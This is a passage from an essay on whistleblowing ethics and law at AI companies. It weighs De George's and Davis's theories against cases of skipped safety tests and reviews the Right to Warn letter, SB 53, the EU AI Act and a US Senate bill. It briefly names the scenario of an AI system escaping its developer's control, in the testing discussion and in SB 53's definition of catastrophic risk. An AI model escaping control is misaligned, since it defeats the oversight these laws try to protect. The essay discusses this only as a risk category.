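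He may, however, require too much evidence before whistleblowing becomes a duty. Ford could crash cars into each other and measure what happened to the fuel tanks. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system that might escape human control, and proof that would satisfy every impartial observer might not exist until the system had escaped. A more sensible standard would require only enough evidence to justify an investigation, because investigators can demand documents that an employee can't get.

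The fifth condition raises a different problem, because a company could free its employees from the duty to speak out by frightening them. Employees of the worst companies can most easily conclude that the condition doesn't hold. If a company punishes dissent and has friends in government, speaking out is dangerous and unlikely to work, so its staff have no duty to try.

Whistleblowers at AI companies can face large personal risks. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. On those figures, an engineer who lost her job would lose roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity alone. Ganz and Koch add that many people in the industry depend on their employer for a visa.

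The condition also gives strange results when several people know the same thing. Suppose five testers know about the missing tests, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting the company to act by going public. Each may reasonably decide that a 10% chance isn't worth her career. If all five went public, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 41%, and probably higher because they would corroborate each other.

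De George could reply that people may still blow the whistle when success is unlikely, but that requiring them to do so would demand heroism. That is a reasonable view of what employees owe strangers, but it seems less reasonable when the employee's own work contributes to the problem.

### Davis and the duty to stop taking part

In "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996), Michael Davis argued that theories like De George's don't fit actual whistleblowers, who usually suffer a great deal for speaking out, often have no particular harm left to prevent, and rarely succeed. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly had argued against launching *Challenger* in cold weather in January 1986. He told the presidential commission about this after the seven astronauts had died.

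Davis thought that the duty comes from complicity in a wrong. On his theory, an employee must reveal what she knows when six conditions hold:

1. She learned it through her work for the organisation.
2. She belongs to the organisation voluntarily.
3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
4. She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she doesn't reveal what she knows.
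5. She has good grounds for both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

Boisjoly couldn't save the astronauts, but if he had kept quiet, he would have been helping his company to mislead the commission.

The two theories differ most clearly when reporting would achieve nothing. Suppose Maya is sure that the regulator will ignore her. De George would say that she has no duty to report the missing tests. On Davis's theory, she still does, because the company is using her 30 results to persuade the public that it ran all 50, and she can stop contributing her work to that deception even if no one listens.

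Davis and De George also disagree about bystanders. A cleaner who finds the test records in a bin has contributed nothing to the deception, so under Davis's theory she has no duty to report them. De George's conditions could require her to. He seems right, since someone who can easily prevent serious harm has a reason to do so even if she did not contribute to it.

Resigning quietly wouldn't satisfy Davis's account in Maya's case, because her results would still be in the company's published report and she would still have a part in the deception. It might be enough for a colleague who worked on an unrelated product, since that colleague would no longer contribute after leaving.

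Davis's third condition has the same weakness as the belief argument for AI jobs, because a tester can escape the duty by deliberately not looking at the release records.

### A hidden breach, an announced change and a lawful danger

Maya's company has secretly broken its published policy, which gives her the strongest case for disclosure. Davis's theory applies directly, because deceiving the public about safety is a serious wrong and her work contributes to it. De George's first condition needs more interpretation, since skipping tests doesn't mean the model will do harm. If the missing tests concerned biological weapons and nobody knows how the model would have performed on them, the danger is serious enough to meet the condition. If the company ran all 50 tests and finished three days late, it has still broken its policy, but an internal complaint would be enough.

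Now suppose the company openly reduces the requirement from 50 tests to 30 and publishes its reasons. This may break a commitment, as Anthropic's withdrawal of the pause arguably did, but anyone can see the change by comparing the two versions. Maya can publicly disagree or resign, but she has no hidden fact to disclose.

She would have one if the published reasons were false. For example, the company might say it dropped 20 tests because they were unreliable, while internal messages showed that its new model had just failed them. Disclosing those messages would expose a deception, and Maya's case would be about as strong as it was for the secret breach.

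The hardest case is a lawful project that a worker thinks could be catastrophic. Suppose an engineer is helping build a system that will do AI research with little supervision. She puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%, while her executives sincerely put it at 1% from the same experiments. If the project and the experiments are already public, the only new information she can disclose is her own estimate. She could expose a lie, however, if the executives privately put the chance at 10% and told the public it was 1%.

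But if the experiments are secret and the executives have said nothing misleading about them, each argument for disclosure is weaker, even though outsiders would learn something important from her. De George's first and fourth conditions depend on a forecast that experts dispute. Davis's account requires that her company be doing something seriously wrong, and she and her executives disagree partly about whether it is. The company hasn't hidden a wrong, so it hasn't lost its claim to confidentiality that way. Disclosure could also make things worse, because details that prove the danger might help a less careful rival build the same system.

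She also has to consider how many other people could make the same decision. Suppose the project is in fact safe, 20 engineers know about it, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly deciding that they must go public. The chance that at least one of them does is then about 64%. The five testers who all stay silent and the 20 engineers who each trust their own judgement make opposite mistakes, and both groups would do better if they could consult someone outside the company.

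Ganz and Koch describe Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which runs the service. If the engineer is still worried after using it, she has a good case for going to an authority that can assess the evidence and keep it secret. Giving the evidence to the press is much harder to justify unless the authorities have failed to act or there is no time to wait for them.

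### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. The 13 signatories, six of them anonymous, included Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

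They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff criticise them openly about risks, as long as trade secrets were protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

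The companies have made the most progress on the first principle. OpenAI had already released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, and Anthropic restricted its own agreements that October. On the second, California now requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but does not require that channel to reach independent experts. Progress on the third is harder to assess, but in 2026 more than 1,200 employees signed a public statement about pacing AI development.

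The fourth has made little progress in the United States. Even Ganz and Koch, who want much stronger laws, don't recommend that American legislators protect public disclosure, because such protection would be unprecedented there.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives special protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Companies may not use contracts to prevent these reports,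 so the law removes much of the conflict between reporting and confidentiality for these employees.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large, and neither does lawful activity of the federal government. This part of the law would therefore not help a Google engineer worried about lawful military use of the company's models.

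SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If Maya's company is one of them and its testing policy is part of that framework, it has broken the law by secretly skipping tests. Any employee may report this to a government agency under California's general whistleblowing law. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days, so she has no violation to report if the company announces the change this way.

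The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the law. It doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent, or make clear which employees count as responsible for safety incidents. A company may try to find out who made an anonymous internal report. An employee can use the internal channel if she reports in good faith, but she can sue over retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief, which is a stricter test. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, though the employee can also seek damages.

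The law's whistleblower protections also exclude contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers. A California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the bill's amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late changes like this for narrowing who qualifies. The title slightly overstates the problem, since ordinary employees can now report a secret breach of a safety framework as a violation of state law.

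### The European Union

European law protects more people. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive, which protects whistleblowers from retaliation, to reports of breaches of the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, this protection began on 2 August 2026.

A guide by Koivula and Koch, written before that date, explains how the directive works. The directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a whistleblower's report. Whistleblowers need reasonable cause to believe that what they report is true and breaks the law. They may report to their company or to a public authority, in either order. For example, an employee could report that a powerful general-purpose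 model has inadequate protection against hackers, which would violate the Act.

They may also go public if they have reported the breach and nobody has dealt with it properly within three months, or in some cases six. They needn't report it first if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent, that reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority is colluding with the company. These rules are close to the fourth principle in the "Right to Warn" letter, though member states have written them into their own laws in different ways.

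The directive's main limit for AI workers is that European law must govern the working relationship. An engineer in San Francisco with an American contract is probably not covered, even if her company sells its model in Europe. The directive also excludes some defence matters. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally, and the most dangerous systems may first be used that way.

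The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models send reports and documents to the EU's AI Office anonymously, in any EU language. The San Francisco engineer might be able to use it, but she would be relying on the office to keep her identity secret rather than on a legal remedy if her employer found out.

### The bill in Congress

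The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the bill went to the health and labour committee. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

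The US Senate bill S. 1792 would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security failures that might let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*, they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The summary does not list the press or the public as recipients of protected reports.

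The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Grassley will probably lose his committee chair. But three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats and could reintroduce it.

The table applies the three measures to the three kinds of matter, assuming that the company and the worker are otherwise covered.

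| Matter | California | European Union | Bill in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret breach of a published safety policy | Any employee may report it to the government if the policy is part of the required framework | Covered if it also breaches the AI Act | Covered if it breaks federal law or leaves a specific danger unaddressed |
| Lawful change, openly announced | Nothing to report if published with reasons in time | Nothing to report | Nothing to report, unless it leaves a specific danger unaddressed |
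| Lawful project that could be catastrophic | Only staff responsible for safety incidents, and only for the listed risks | Not covered unless it breaches EU law | Covered if the company fails to respond to a specific danger |

### What the companies' own policies add

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, with a hotline that staff can use anonymously. That same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy and to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the officer in charge of the policy would go to the board.

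Anthropic's channel suits someone in Maya's position, but it would not help the engineer worried about a lawful project much, because a project can comply with the policy and still be dangerous. A channel inside a company also depends on the people who run it. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board control it, independently of the executives and the legal department. They also want the law to protect people whose job is to find problems, since an employer might otherwise argue that a tester who reports a danger was only doing her job and isn't a whistleblower.

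Little public evidence shows how well these channels work, and the best-known cases are disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent board members a memo about weak security, and OpenAI fired him in April 2024, before it published its policy. He said the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal, and accused him of sharing internal information, which he said was harmless.

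In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 addresses this difficulty by shifting the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But child safety concerns don't count as catastrophic risks under SB 53, so someone in her position would usually have to show that she had reported a breach of some law.

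In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that OpenAI's staff agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

Reports made under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders won't normally see them. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from safety staff that the office has reviewed. This will give some idea of how often these employees go to the state, but not of how many raised a concern only inside their company.
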